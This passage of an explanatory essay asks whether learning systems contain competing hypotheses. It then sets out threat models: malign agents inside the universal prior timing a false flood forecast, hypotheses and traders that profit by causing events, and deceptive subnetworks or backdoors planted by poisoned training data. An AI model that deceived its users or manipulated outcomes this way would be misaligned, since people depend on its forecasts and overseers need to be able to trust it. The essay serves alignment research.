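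An earlier study by Chiang and colleagues found the two methods about equal. Peleg and Hein traced this to the starting values, which were so large that training stalled soon after it fitted the data. With those values, the trained networks scored only 83.6%. Peleg and Hein also found that widening the networks improved the trained ones and left the random ones mostly unchanged, so the benefit of width came from gradient descent. Extra depth harmed both about equally, which suggests that the architecture caused the harm.

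Peleg and Hein used 16 images and Mingard and colleagues used 10,000. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, examined training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 parameters, each either +1 or −1. Drawing networks at random until one fit the training data would have taken far too long, so they used a method from physics. The computer flips a few parameters at a time and tracks how often it has visited each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy. It lowers the chance of returning to the combinations it has visited most, until it visits all of them about equally often. The amount by which it had to lower the chance for each combination shows how many parameter settings have that combination.

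Across three architectures and two sets of images, the advantage of gradient descent over drawing networks at random generally shrank as the training set grew. This largely reconciles the earlier results. With very little data, the training algorithm strongly influences which fitting network appears, but with more data, most fitting networks behave similarly. However, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, random drawing fails to generalise when the width is large compared with the depth, and gradient descent is necessary.

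Nobody can run the direct test on a language model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated a chance of about one in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup> that randomly drawn parameters would closely reproduce Pythia 31M, a tiny language model by current standards.

They think training real networks probably doesn't sample from the posterior. The noisy process that would do so in principle takes unrealistically long to reach its long-run distribution, and ordinary stochastic gradient descent departs from the posterior on small scales. They endorse a weaker claim, that the chance of ending in a given area of low loss is proportional to the prior probability of its whole *basin*, the region of parameter space from which training flows down to that area. Within the basin, the distribution is still wrong. If they are right, the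 posterior is a reasonable guide to which broad kind of network training will produce, but it doesn't give the exact probability of a network with a particular rare defect.

### A bag of competing hypotheses inside one network

Training might select a hypothesis instead of building one if the candidates already exist when training starts. This idea is popular among alignment researchers and draws on the *lottery ticket hypothesis*. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* recounts that Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed this hypothesis in 2018. They claimed that a large, randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that can reach about the same accuracy as the full network when trained alone.

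To find a ticket, researchers train the whole network, delete the connections with the smallest weights, and reset the rest to their initial values. They repeat this until only a small fraction of the connections remains. The procedure shows that the small network is trainable, but not that it could do the task before training or that ordinary training of the large network works by finding it.

Later experiments complicated even the original claim. In large image classifiers, the method worked only if researchers reset the connections to their values from early in training rather than to their initial values. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes this version of the method. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) reports that, with a more stable training method, resetting to the initial values works in large networks too. The existence of trainable subnetworks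 therefore looks fairly robust, but finding them depends on the details of training.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, addresses a much stronger reading in *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis*, which is that some subnetwork is already fairly good at the task when training starts, and training strengthens it and suppresses the others. He finds it plausible that a random network contains simple parts such as edge detectors, but not that it contains a part that responds to dogs. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with their size that a realistic network could contain only a tiny fraction of them.

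Commenters replied with an experiment in which researchers never trained a network's random weights and only chose which connections to delete. The resulting network correctly classified about 65% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would score 10%. Another commenter cited a proof that a random network can contain an approximate copy of a given circuit without being very much larger than that circuit.

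Wentworth argues that deleting connections is itself a kind of training. Suppose a network has many connections between each pair of units, with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Keeping only those with weights 8, 4 and 1 gives a total weight of 13, and other choices give any other whole number. Deletion could therefore produce almost any circuit, including a dog detector, but it would be odd to say that the original network already contained one. Before the deletions, the relevant units do not respond to dogs, because everything else connected to them interferes, so nothing in particular would lead gradient descent to strengthen them.

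Wentworth proposes a different kind of ticket. For example, a network might have two parameters, *a* and *b*, that both start at 1, and multiply its input by *a* × *b*. If we change the parameters by small amounts Δ*a* and Δ*b*, the multiplier is approximately 1 + Δ*a* + Δ*b*. The functions that this approximation can express make up the network's *tangent space* at its starting point, and these are Wentworth's tickets. Training selects one that fits the data.

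The approximation works if the parameters barely move. If we use it to get a multiplier of 1.2, we add 0.1 to each parameter and actually get 1.21. If we use it to get a multiplier of 4, we add 1.5 to each and actually get 6.25. In very wide networks, each parameter needs to move only a little because so many contribute to the output. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains that, under certain conditions, the approximation becomes exact in the limit of infinite width.

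The evidence for real networks is mixed. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the *neural tangent kernel*, the mathematical description of training in this limit. Even with ten times as many samples, they missed functions that accounted for about a third of the probability under ordinary training. In the discussion of *exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis*, a commenter doubts that the approximation holds at all for the latest language models.

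Even where the tangent space description holds, it is a poor match for a Bayesian mixture. The tickets are a continuous range of parameter changes, and the network computes only one of them at a time. Rule C could regain its weight in the mixture after a run of tails, but an unselected function in the tangent space makes no forecasts, and the network keeps no record of how well that function would have predicted.

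In the comments under *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski states the general idea as the *ensemble learning hypothesis*, under which a big network is basically a large collection of hypotheses and learning sorts through them for a good one. This "ensemble" is inside a single network, unlike the ensembles of separately trained predictors discussed elsewhere. Demski supposes the hypothesis is true in order to ask whether a network could contain deceptive hypotheses before training begins, and calls the resulting argument "a bit sloppy".

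The best evidence for the ensemble learning hypothesis would be parts of an untrained network that already track the right answers with no connections deleted, and that gain influence during training while changing little internally. If useful parts instead form gradually from pieces that did nothing similar before, training is building a hypothesis. The experiments that delete connections do not distinguish between these possibilities, because they change the network they are meant to examine.

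### A network that computes a mixture as it runs

After training, a network's parameters are fixed, but it can still change its forecasts as it processes a long input. The calculation from input to output, called the *forward pass*, can imitate Bayes' rule.

To see why, suppose we create millions of training records from the coin rules, choosing rule A, B or C at random for each record and flipping a coin that follows it. We train a network to predict every flip from the flips before it. Among the records that start with heads, the second flip is also heads 71.2% of the time, because rule A produced more of those records than rule C did. A forecast of 0.712 gives the lowest average log loss on those second flips, so training pushes the network towards it. The Bayesian mixture makes the same forecast after one head. The network's prior comes from the training data. If we had chosen rule A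 twice as often as each of the other rules, the network would learn to start with twice as much confidence in A as in each of the others.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) extended this approach in *Learning Universal Predictors*, replacing the three coin rules with random computer programs. The programs were written in a minimal language with seven instructions that can in principle express any computation. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and trained networks to predict its output, up to 256 symbols long, using 500,000 training steps with 128 sequences in each. The ideal predictor for unlimited data of this kind is Solomonoff's mixture over all programs.

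Nobody can compute Solomonoff's mixture, so Grau-Moya and colleagues had no exact standard to compare the networks with in this experiment. The networks did better than a loose bound calculated from the programs that generated the sequences, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. Some of what the networks learned carried over to other tasks, although the gain in accuracy on a set of algorithmic problems was small.

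A simpler experiment compared trained networks with an exact Bayesian mixture. The data came from random sources in which the chance of the next symbol depends on a varying number of recent symbols, and an efficient algorithm can compute the correct mixture for these sources. On sequences of the length used in training, the largest *Transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, made almost the same forecasts as the mixture. On sequences four times as long, the Transformers failed, while the LSTM, an older type of network, did better.

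Bayes' rule works the same way at any length, so the Transformers had learned only a calculation that gives the same answers as the rule within the range of their training. A network can also match a mixture's forecasts without representing its members. For the coin, it could count the heads and tails and convert the two counts directly into a forecast, with nothing inside it that corresponds to rule A or rule C. To show that hypotheses compete in the forward pass, researchers would have to find internal quantities that behave like posterior weights, and show that altering them changes the forecasts as Bayes' rule predicts.

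Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that when language models learn a new task from a few examples in their input, this may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot guarantee that even their own networks are universal in the way that predictor is. But the experiments show that one hypothesis, adjusted step by step, can become a predictor that behaves like a mixture. Christiano's MAP comparison could therefore be right about training and still miss much of what the trained network does.

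### Whether an ensemble of networks approximates a Bayesian mixture

Researchers disagree about whether the average of a *deep ensemble* (an ensemble of neural networks) is Bayesian, partly because they have different priors in mind.

*Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2021) makes the case in favour. An exact Bayesian prediction would average over every setting of millions of parameters, weighted by the posterior. In practice, one can use only about 10 to 100 settings. Settings from the same basin make nearly the same predictions, so one good setting from each of several basins gives a better approximation than many from a single basin. Training from different starting points roughly achieves this. The settings need not be random draws from the posterior, because the aim is only to approximate the average.

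Wilson and Izmailov support this with comparisons to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but much more faithful way of sampling from the posterior. On a small curve-fitting problem, the reference used 5,000 samples, and an ensemble of 50 networks came closer to it than a popular Bayesian approximation that stays within one basin. On blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs, deep ensembles were again much closer to the reference than that approximation, and about as close as several sampling methods that are more clearly Bayesian.

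They also answer the argument, based on Minka's note, that ensembles combine models while Bayesian averages select one. They point out that the members of a deep ensemble also converge as data accumulate and the posterior narrows to one model. This is a fair reply for networks of the same kind trained on the same data, and it matches the bagged coin predictors, which drew closer together with more flips. It means that an ensemble, like a Bayesian average, becomes confident. The evidence also concerns typical predictions. Even if ten members were perfect draws from the posterior, they would usually miss a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 1%.

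He and colleagues found that gradient descent does not perform a Bayesian update in infinitely wide networks trained to minimise squared error, a case that mathematicians can solve exactly. Before training, such a network is a random function from a Gaussian process, whose *kernel* specifies how closely the outputs on any two inputs tend to vary together. Training corrects the output on each training example, and each correction spreads to other inputs. A Bayesian update would spread the corrections according to the original kernel, but gradient descent spreads them according to a different one, the neural tangent kernel.

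Suppose the untrained network's outputs on one training image and one new image each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If training has to raise the first output by 1, a Bayesian update raises the second by 0.5, but training under the tangent kernel might raise it by only 0.3. Across many training runs, the output on the new image would then have a variance of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the Bayesian posterior. He et al. explain that the trained functions can be interpreted as samples from a Gaussian-process posterior only if the tangent kernel is a multiple of the covariance kernel of the untrained network's outputs, which it is not for standard networks.

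This is because all layers of the network contribute to the tangent kernel, while the random variation before training reflects only part of it. He and colleagues supply the missing variation by adding to each member a random function that stays fixed during training. In the infinite-width limit, each trained member is then an exact draw from a posterior. The corrected ensemble has the same average prediction as a standard one, but its members disagree at least as much, and often more. A standard ensemble may therefore be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs even in this idealised setting.

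Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) proved in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that a deep ensemble is an exact Bayesian average if one may choose the prior after seeing the data. This is called *empirical Bayes*, and it usually means picking the prior that gives the observed data the highest probability.

For the ten coin flips with eight heads, a prior with equal weights on the three rules gives the record a probability of 0.0023. Putting half the weight on rule A and half on rule B raises this to 0.0035, and putting all of it on rule A raises it to 0.0043, the maximum. The learned prior therefore puts all its weight on rule A. Because no other rule has any weight, applying Bayes' rule gives a posterior equal to the prior.

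A neural network usually has many parameter settings that fit the training data equally well. The best learned prior can divide its weight among any of these settings but must give none to the rest. Since all the settings with weight have the same likelihood, Bayes' rule again leaves the weights unchanged. If each member of an ensemble has reached the highest possible likelihood, as the proof assumes, then giving the members equal weights is one such prior, and the ensemble's average equals the Bayesian prediction. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that one could call such priors too strong, since they "trivialize Bayesian inference".

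These results are compatible. Wilson and Izmailov claim an approximate match to a posterior under a prior fixed in advance. In a case where one can check the match, He and colleagues show that it is not exact. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues get an exact match by letting the data determine the prior. They point out that Wild and colleagues also assumed a fixed prior in a 2024 paper, which concluded that ensembles are not Bayesian unless their members train jointly with an explicit reward for diversity.

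For safety, the exact result offers the least assurance of the three. A prior of ten points gives each a weight of 0.1, so the ln(1/*w*) bound on excess loss relative to any of them is only 2.3. But everything outside the ten has a weight of zero, which makes the bound infinite, and no later evidence can raise that weight. After the learned prior has settled on rule A, fifty tails in a row would not give rule C any weight.

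The theorem also puts no condition on how the members behave outside the training data. Ten networks that fit every training example as well as possible meet its conditions even if they all fail on the same unusual input, and so do ten identical copies of one network. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest that choosing the most diverse of the optimal priors might improve estimates of uncertainty, but their proof gives no method for finding it.

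The equality with Bayes' rule holds only for the training data, because a standard ensemble keeps weighting its members equally when new outcomes arrive.

### What competes, what is reweighted, and when

To decide which arguments apply to a system, we can start with what the computer stores. If it stores several predictors, each with its own forecast and adjustable influence, the system is literally a mixture or a market. If it stores one set of parameters, any competition between predictors inside it is an interpretation that needs evidence.

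| System | What could compete | What the data change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture, or market of full Kelly bettors | hypotheses or bettors | weights or wealth | after each outcome |
| One network in training | possible parameter settings, or perhaps parts of the network | the parameters | at each training step |
| One finished network reading a long input | perhaps patterns represented in the forward pass | internal activity and forecasts | as it reads the input |
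| Ensemble of finished networks | the members, if someone compares them | nothing, unless someone retrains or reweights them | at retraining |

The next check is whether a candidate loses influence after it predicts badly, as it would in a mixture but not in an ensemble of finished networks. To test a single network, we can give it a record that fits one pattern and then switches to another. If its forecasts move gradually to the new pattern, at about the speed Bayes' rule predicts, the network is behaving like a mixture on that kind of data. The test should include records longer than those in training, since the Transformers failed on longer records.

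Starting again with an empty input shows where the change took place. If the forecasts return to their original values, the reweighting happened in the forward pass and did not persist. If they don't, the system has stored something, either in its parameters or in a separate memory.

Retraining the same network with different random seeds helps distinguish a MAP search from posterior draws. If the trained networks behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, training is poorly described as finding a single best hypothesis, and the frequencies of the different behaviours roughly show the distribution that training draws from. If the networks behave the same, training may reliably find the same optimum, or it may draw from a posterior with nearly all its weight on one behaviour.

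One product can fit more than one row of the table. A chatbot with fixed parameters may reweight patterns within a conversation, without the reweighting carrying over to the next one. If its developer retrains it every month on those conversations, the data also change the parameters, so a behaviour that gained influence in one conversation can affect the next version.

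## Testing the claim that a malign subagent can take control

A malign part of a predictor can do deliberate harm only if it gains influence over the output and keeps it until a moment that matters. Parts gain influence differently in mixtures, markets, ensembles and single networks, so the claim needs a separate test for each.

### Agents inside the universal prior

The claim began with Solomonoff's mixture over all computer programs. Researchers call the mixture's starting weights the *universal prior*. Each extra bit of code halves a program's weight, but running time has no effect, so a short program can have a large weight even if it simulates a whole universe for billions of years.

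Suppose the river town used this predictor and fed it years of readings from a rain gauge. One program that predicts the gauge simulates our universe and outputs what happens at that spot. Christiano argued in 2016 that this program would have a dangerous competitor. The competitor simulates another universe, whose inhabitants imitate the gauge for their own purposes.

The argument needs such a universe to have a short description. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu roughly estimates its length using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few fixed rules. The rules take about 6 bytes of code, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life takes perhaps 8, and a rule for reading output from the grid takes about 2. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess, and Xu allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the total.

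If life evolves in that universe, it may spread until it controls most of the universe. Its scientists may discover that their physics is simple and conclude that events in their universe affect the universal prior. If they care about what happens in other universes, they have a reason to use this influence, because someone elsewhere may be using the prior to make an important decision.

They then need to control what their program outputs. A program that simulates a universe must include a rule for turning events into bits, such as "report the state of this cell every million steps". The inhabitants can work out which rules are simplest and put their message in the places those rules read from. In one of Xu's examples, a program simulates our own universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if not. We could control that program's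 output by moving the iron, although such a complicated rule would have very little weight.

The inhabitants also have to predict the rain gauge well, or their program will lose its weight too early. They would do this by simulating universes like ours and finding the places where somebody relies on the universal prior. They can ignore every case in which they have nothing to gain. Xu guesses that they would care about one universe in a million to one in a billion, and about one decision in a thousand. If they concentrate their predictions on those cases, they can give each case a billion to a trillion times more probability, which has the same effect as making their program 30 to 40 bits shorter.

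After years of accurate forecasts, they give a false one on the day the town must decide about its flood gates. Whether their program would outweigh the honest one by then depends on the relative lengths of the two descriptions. The argument can also fail at any earlier step.

### Whether the agents could do it

Cohen's main objection is that the inhabitants can't know which events their program reports. The program writes its output to a tape that nothing inside the simulated universe can read. In the discussion of *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen gives the example of a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. That leaves 3<sup>80</sup> possibilities, or about 10<sup>38</sup>. However intelligent the inhabitants are, they can only guess which is right, because the physics of their universe gives them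 no evidence.

Christiano replied that much the same difficulty applies to the honest program, because only a tiny fraction of the rules for reading bits out of our universe pick out one particular instrument on one planet. The inhabitants only have to cover more of the likely rules than the honest program does, without finding the right one. They can try many rules at once by arranging matter in star-sized clumps, controlling the highest-energy collisions in their universe or building a quadrillion cameras, though they would never learn whether any of this had worked.

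This answers the claim that control is impossible, but not the question of whether anyone would try to take it. Cohen expects most inhabitants to oppose a false forecast, since they would believe their universe keeps running only while its output is accurate. Christiano points out that the civilisation doesn't need to be firmly committed. If there is only a 1% chance that it makes the attempt, its program's weight falls by a factor of 100, equivalent to about 7 extra bits of code.

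The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). No computer can run the universal prior, so agents inside a computer program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They can simulate people who use a practical substitute, but such a substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates billions of years of history before making its first forecast is extremely slow. The agents would then be able to influence only the universal prior, whose users they can't study.

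A commenter answered that influence doesn't require a full simulation. For example, an expert who advises a government alongside nine others can guess what will win its trust without simulating it. The commenter also defended the idealised argument as a first step that theorists can correct later for the limits of real computers. Nostalgebraist replied that this works only if the idealisation leaves out something minor. The thin layer of air next to a wing, for example, takes up almost no space, but a calculation that ignores it gets the forces badly wrong. The argument is therefore weakest for predictors that people could build.

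Penalising slow programs may not remove the problem entirely. Xu reports an argument by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, that the fastest way to solve a task may be to search for a predictor and then run it. Finding a very fast predictor takes a longer search, so the fastest program overall may run a predictor that is slower than it could be. A malign predictor could use the extra time to pursue its own goals.

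Several civilisations might also try to influence the same decision in different directions and cancel one another out. Xu answers that the universal prior favours simple universes so strongly that one civilisation may dominate any given version of the prior. Even if a hundred civilisations were equally powerful, they could agree that each will act with a probability of 1%.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by Wyeth, lists further conditions the argument needs. Intelligent life has to appear fairly early, because pointing to a very late time can take a lot of code. The civilisation must have enormous computing power and care a great deal about other universes. Its program also loses weight over time, because moments that are both important and easy to specify become rarer, and each one that passes without interference is evidence against the hypothesis. Wyeth no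 longer thinks the argument has an obvious logical flaw, but still guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". That seems a fair judgement, since the argument fails if any one of these conditions is not met.

Wyeth's partial change of mind came from the fact that Solomonoff's predictor has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer. Its prior treats data from a computer no differently from data from the inside of a star. The honest program therefore needs code to specify that the data come from a machine that somebody uses to make decisions. The simulators' program can leave out much of this code, because the simulators care only about such machines.

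A review published under Xu's post argues that many learners share this weakness. According to the review, the attack needs only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the learner's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what kinds of simulators are likely to exist. A powerful neural network might meet all three conditions, but the attack would then take place in the network's reasoning about its situation and would not require rival programs to compete for weight.

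### Why the loss bound does not help

The ln(1/*w*) bound limits a mixture's total excess loss, but a malign hypothesis needs very little of the loss that the bound permits. In bits, the bound is log<sub>2</sub>(1/*w*), so if the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 2<sup>-50</sup>, the mixture can lose up to 50 bits more than the true hypothesis does.

Suppose the town has time to close only one of its two gates. The true hypothesis is certain that the water will come from the east, but a malign hypothesis has enough weight to lower the mixture's forecast for the east to 49%, so the town closes the west gate and is flooded from the east. The mixture's excess loss is the base-2 logarithm of 1/0.49, or 1.03 bits, and the bound allows 48 such errors.

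A malign hypothesis can even keep most of the mixture's weight after a badly wrong forecast. Suppose its prior weight is 2<sup>-40</sup>, which is 1,024 times the truth's, and the two predict equally well for years while all other hypotheses drop out. The ratio between their weights is then still 1,024. Before a downpour that causes a flood, the truth gives rain a probability of 99% and the malign hypothesis gives it 1%, so the mixture's forecast is 1.1%. After the flood, the malign hypothesis still has ten times the truth's weight. If both repeat their forecasts before the next such downpour, the mixture's forecast is 9.6%, and the truth has more weight only after the second flood.

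The bound does protect a town that is cautious enough. In this example, the true hypothesis alone adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the forecast, and no malign hypothesis can remove that contribution. If the town had closed its gates whenever the forecast for a downpour exceeded one in two thousand, it would have escaped both floods, though it might also have had many false alarms. The consensus algorithm, which asks for help when plausible hypotheses disagree, also relies on the true hypothesis keeping some weight.

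A similar argument appears in the comments under Wyeth's post. One commenter proposed a version of Solomonoff's predictor restricted to programs of limited length and running time, and trusted it because the bound on its errors still holds. Another replied that a program with its own goals can stay well within the bound while choosing when to predict falsely, and offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of why the bound would rule such programs out.

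### When hypotheses can change what they predict

So far the malign hypothesis has gained weight by predicting events that it did not cause. Demski describes how a hypothesis could also gain weight by making events harder for its rivals to predict. He compares this to *evolving to extinction*, in which natural selection favours a trait that harms the species. A gene that made its carriers give off a poisonous gas could spread if the gas harmed them slightly less than everyone else, even as the population shrank.

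Demski's example is a Bayesian mixture that also produces diagnostic logs, in which each hypothesis can print text for the engineers to read. If one hypothesis printed advice that made the world more orderly, all the hypotheses would forecast better, so that hypothesis would gain no weight relative to the others. It would gain weight if its text caused something that only it had predicted.

Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and one prints a tip that leads readers to buy shares in an obscure company. That hypothesis gives a jump in the share price a probability of 0.9, and its rival gives it 0.01. If the price jumps, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.01, so they move from even to 90 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis that printed the tip. If the price doesn't jump, the odds move to 9.9 to 1 against that hypothesis. If the tip works 90% of the time, printing it strongly favours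 the hypothesis on average.

The interference makes the mixture as a whole predict worse. The mixture gave the jump a probability of 0.455, for a log loss of 0.79. Without interference, if both hypotheses had given an ordinary day a probability of 0.99, the loss would have been 0.01. The malign hypothesis still gains weight, because Bayes' rule shifts weight toward hypotheses that predict better than the others.

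The loss bound still holds because it applies only to the events that took place, not to the calmer events that would have taken place without the manipulation.

With only two hypotheses, most of the damage is brief. The manipulator has 98.9% of the weight, so if it repeats the trick, the mixture gives the jump a probability of 0.89 and its loss is only 0.12. Demski's worse outcome requires many hypotheses that keep surprising the others in new ways. The mixture would then come to favour hypotheses that make events as unpredictable as possible for the mixture as a whole, as long as at least one member can predict them.

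Readers of Demski's argument objected that a hypothesis is a fixed mathematical object, which cannot want a higher score or print a message. But in a working system, each hypothesis may be a piece of code that does several things when it runs. Demski explains that "want" is shorthand for a selection effect. If one program in a million happens to print tips that make its own forecasts come true, Bayes' rule will raise its weight, and so its influence, even if it has nothing like a desire or a plan and simulates no civilisation.

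The objection is correct that a hypothesis can take control only if it can affect events. Removing the logs would not be enough to prevent this if people act on the forecasts, because a forecast can also change what happens. But a hypothesis with 1% of the weight can move the mixture's forecast by at most one percentage point. Without logs or some other channel, it would usually have to gain a lot of weight through ordinary accuracy before it could manipulate anything. The manipulative program must also be on the list from the start, because Bayes' rule only changes the weights of existing hypotheses.

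### Traders who profit from what they cause

In a market of full Kelly bettors, wealth changes by the same rule as posterior weight. Suppose a trader with 0.1% of the money can arrange events that it gives a probability of 0.9 and every other trader gives 0.01. After one such event it has 8% of the money, and after two it has 89%.

Markets also reward causing an unlikely event far more than preventing it. If a contract that pays $1 for a dam failure costs 1 cent, a saboteur can multiply their money by 100. A guard who can guarantee the dam's safety pays 99 cents for the opposite contract and earns about 1%. Demski calls this the entropy-market problem. It is also called the assassination-market problem, because a market on how long a public figure will live lets people profit by killing that person.

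In 2013, according to the American magazine Reason, one such market, a website called "Assassination Market", collected bitcoin bounties on officials including President Obama and Ben Bernanke, then head of the US central bank. The largest bounty, on Bernanke, was worth just over $1 million when the magazine wrote about it. All the named officials were still alive five years later, but this is only partly reassuring because they were unusually hard to kill. Sports betting is a more common example, because an athlete can profit by losing on purpose. Sports authorities rely on close scrutiny and penalties to prevent this.

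Demski has also proposed changing the contracts so that causing an event and preventing it pay equally well. For the dam, a buyer of the 1-cent contract would deposit an extra 98 cents, which they always get back. The saboteur would then pay 99 cents and receive $1.98, doubling their money instead of multiplying it by 100. The guard would borrow 98 cents towards the 99-cent contract and double their money too. But this change also reduces the reward for honestly forecasting rare events, and the saboteur could partly undo it by borrowing against the deposit.

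Limited wealth prevents some kinds of manipulation. A Kelly bettor with 1% of the money can move the price by at most one percentage point, just as a hypothesis with 1% of the weight can. The bettor also cannot win more than the other traders have staked, so if the stakes are small, it has little reason to cause an event that is expensive to bring about.

But a trader with little money can still profit from an event that is easy to cause. Unlike a Bayesian hypothesis, it can also wait to bet until a decisive question arises. If richer traders don't bet on that question, even a small bet can set the price, as in Barbu and Lay's classifier.

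In some markets, a manipulator can get their money back. In *futarchy*, a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, a government would use prediction markets to choose its policies. Traders would bet on what will happen if the government adopts a policy, and get their money back if the government doesn't adopt it. A rich trader could bet heavily that a good policy will lead to disaster. If the government believes the price, it drops the policy, nobody finds out whether the trader was wrong, and the trader can use the same money again. An honest trader could bet the other way, but would need enough money to move the price back.

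*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that public market prices can also make a forecast self-fulfilling or self-defeating, by coordinating the behaviour of voters, donors, journalists and institutions. For example, if donors abandon a candidate whose price falls, a trader who has bet on that candidate's defeat may bring it about by pushing the price down.

This depends on traders being able to affect the events they bet on. In *Logical Induction*, traders bet on mathematical statements, whose truth they cannot change, so they cannot make money by causing the surprises they predict. The market's prices could still mislead people who use them to make decisions.

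### Members of an ensemble do not compete

The members of an ensemble train separately and keep equal weights, so none of them gains when another does badly. A member that made the world less predictable would still have the same weight, so the pressure Demski describes is absent.

Suppose nine of ten forecasters are honest and give a downpour a probability of 0.9, while the tenth is malign and gives it zero. The average is 0.81, which is still high enough for the town to close its gates. The malign forecaster can change the town's decision only when the other nine are already close to the threshold.

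This protection depends on how often training produces malign members. If each run independently has a 10% chance of producing one, the chance that at least six out of ten are malign is about 0.015%. At 80% per run, it is 97%. The runs may also not be independent. If they always turn out alike, as Demski suspects they nearly do, a 10% chance that one run is malign is also a 10% chance that the whole ensemble is. That is roughly 700 times the chance of a malign majority if the runs were independent.

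Nobody knows which of these figures is realistic. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* says that Christiano used roughly the same argument to claim that the preferences built into neural networks are also likely to generalise catastrophically. In a mixture, the danger would come from the prior and the competition for weight, whereas in an ensemble it would come from the training method that all the members share. *How likely are malign priors over objectives*, an unfinished survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that such preferences matter a great deal and that researchers don't understand them well.

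The way people manage an ensemble can also make its members compete again. If a developer drops the least accurate members every month, or gives more weight to the most accurate, a member's influence again depends on how well it performs relative to the others. If the ensemble's forecasts also affect the events used to judge it, a member that causes events it can predict but that surprise the others will tend to survive. Checking for this means looking at how the developer chooses and replaces members as well as how their outputs are averaged.

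### Deceptive subnetworks before training

A single network raises the question of whether anything inside it could compete for control. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argues that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis imply that a network contains deceptive parts before training begins.

Suppose we train a forecaster on ten years of ordinary weather records. A saboteur could copy these records and add a few days on which a strange pattern of gauge readings is labelled "no rain". A network trained on the altered copy might make the same forecasts as ours on every ordinary day, but fail whenever the strange pattern appears. Researchers call this a *backdoor*, and experiments with poisoned training data have shown that these attacks can work.

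If training works by finding a suitable subnetwork that exists from the start, the subnetwork that makes the backdoor possible must already be in the untrained network, so it is also there when we train on the clean records. Since it predicts those records well, nothing in them would make training "reject this lottery ticket", as Demski puts it, and training might select it.

Demski first thought of this as an argument against that form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but later became less sure. Plans that start with a harmless network and try to keep it harmless at every step of training could not begin if the untrained network already contained deception.

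One commenter suggested that honest subnetworks might greatly outnumber the deceptive one. All of them would fit the clean records equally well, and the network's behaviour would follow the majority. Demski accepted this as a possible answer, if somebody can show that a particular training method produces a large enough honest majority.

The same commenter suggested that the subnetwork might become deceptive only through training on the poisoned records. By analogy, someone could perhaps brainwash you into committing murder when you hear a code word. The "ticket" for a murderer is already present in you, but that ticket is just you, and you won't kill anyone unless you are brainwashed. Demski agreed that this fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis, which concerns subnetworks that can learn a task, but thought it fits less well with the tangent space version, in which training selects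 from functions that are available at the start.

Even in the tangent space version, the untrained network does not compute those functions, so no part of it is already set to respond when the strange pattern appears. The clean records are not evidence for or against the backdoor, so they give no reason for training to select it over the huge number of other functions that fit them just as well. The argument therefore shows that training data alone cannot rule out a backdoor, but not that one is likely.

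Another commenter doubted that a weak tendency to deceive would grow. Bad liars gain nothing by lying, and training might similarly remove the tendency before it becomes useful. Demski replied that this will vary between training methods.

Demski's argument about manipulation could also apply inside a network, if its parts are competing hypotheses. He imagines a network whose last layer weights the outputs of several subnetworks. A manipulative subnetwork could survive occasional bad forecasts if it was still the best overall, and it could keep its rivals' weights low by causing events that they predict badly. This can't happen while the network trains on a fixed set of old records, because its outputs can't change them. It becomes possible if the developer keeps training the network on events that its forecasts have influenced. But it also requires the network to be a bag of hypotheses,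 and there is still no direct evidence that networks are.

### When the harm comes from the thing predicted

Wentworth describes a case in which changing how a learner combines its hypotheses would not prevent manipulation. Dr Nefarious is an agent in the outside world who wants to manipulate people through their predictions of him, and we ask a model what he will do. The model's answer is informative only if it depends on what he will really do, but that dependence lets him influence us by choosing his behaviour with the answer in mind.

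Suppose Dr Nefarious knows that the town consults an excellent forecaster and pays any ransom that would prevent a predicted flood, so he decides to break the dam unless the town pays him. The forecaster correctly predicts that there will be a flood if the town refuses, and the town pays. If the forecaster couldn't have predicted his actions, he might not have made the threat. Any accurate forecaster would give the same answer, whether it was a mixture, a market, an ensemble or a single network.

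Wentworth concludes that this is a problem of *outer alignment* (whether we have asked a system for the right thing), because we can't say what a good answer about Dr Nefarious would be, even from a perfect predictor. Many researchers would have called it a problem of *inner alignment* (whether the trained system pursues what we asked for), because the model represents a hostile agent. Demski thinks a problem can belong to both categories, and that agents favoured by a learner's prior deserve separate study because they cause rare but catastrophic errors.

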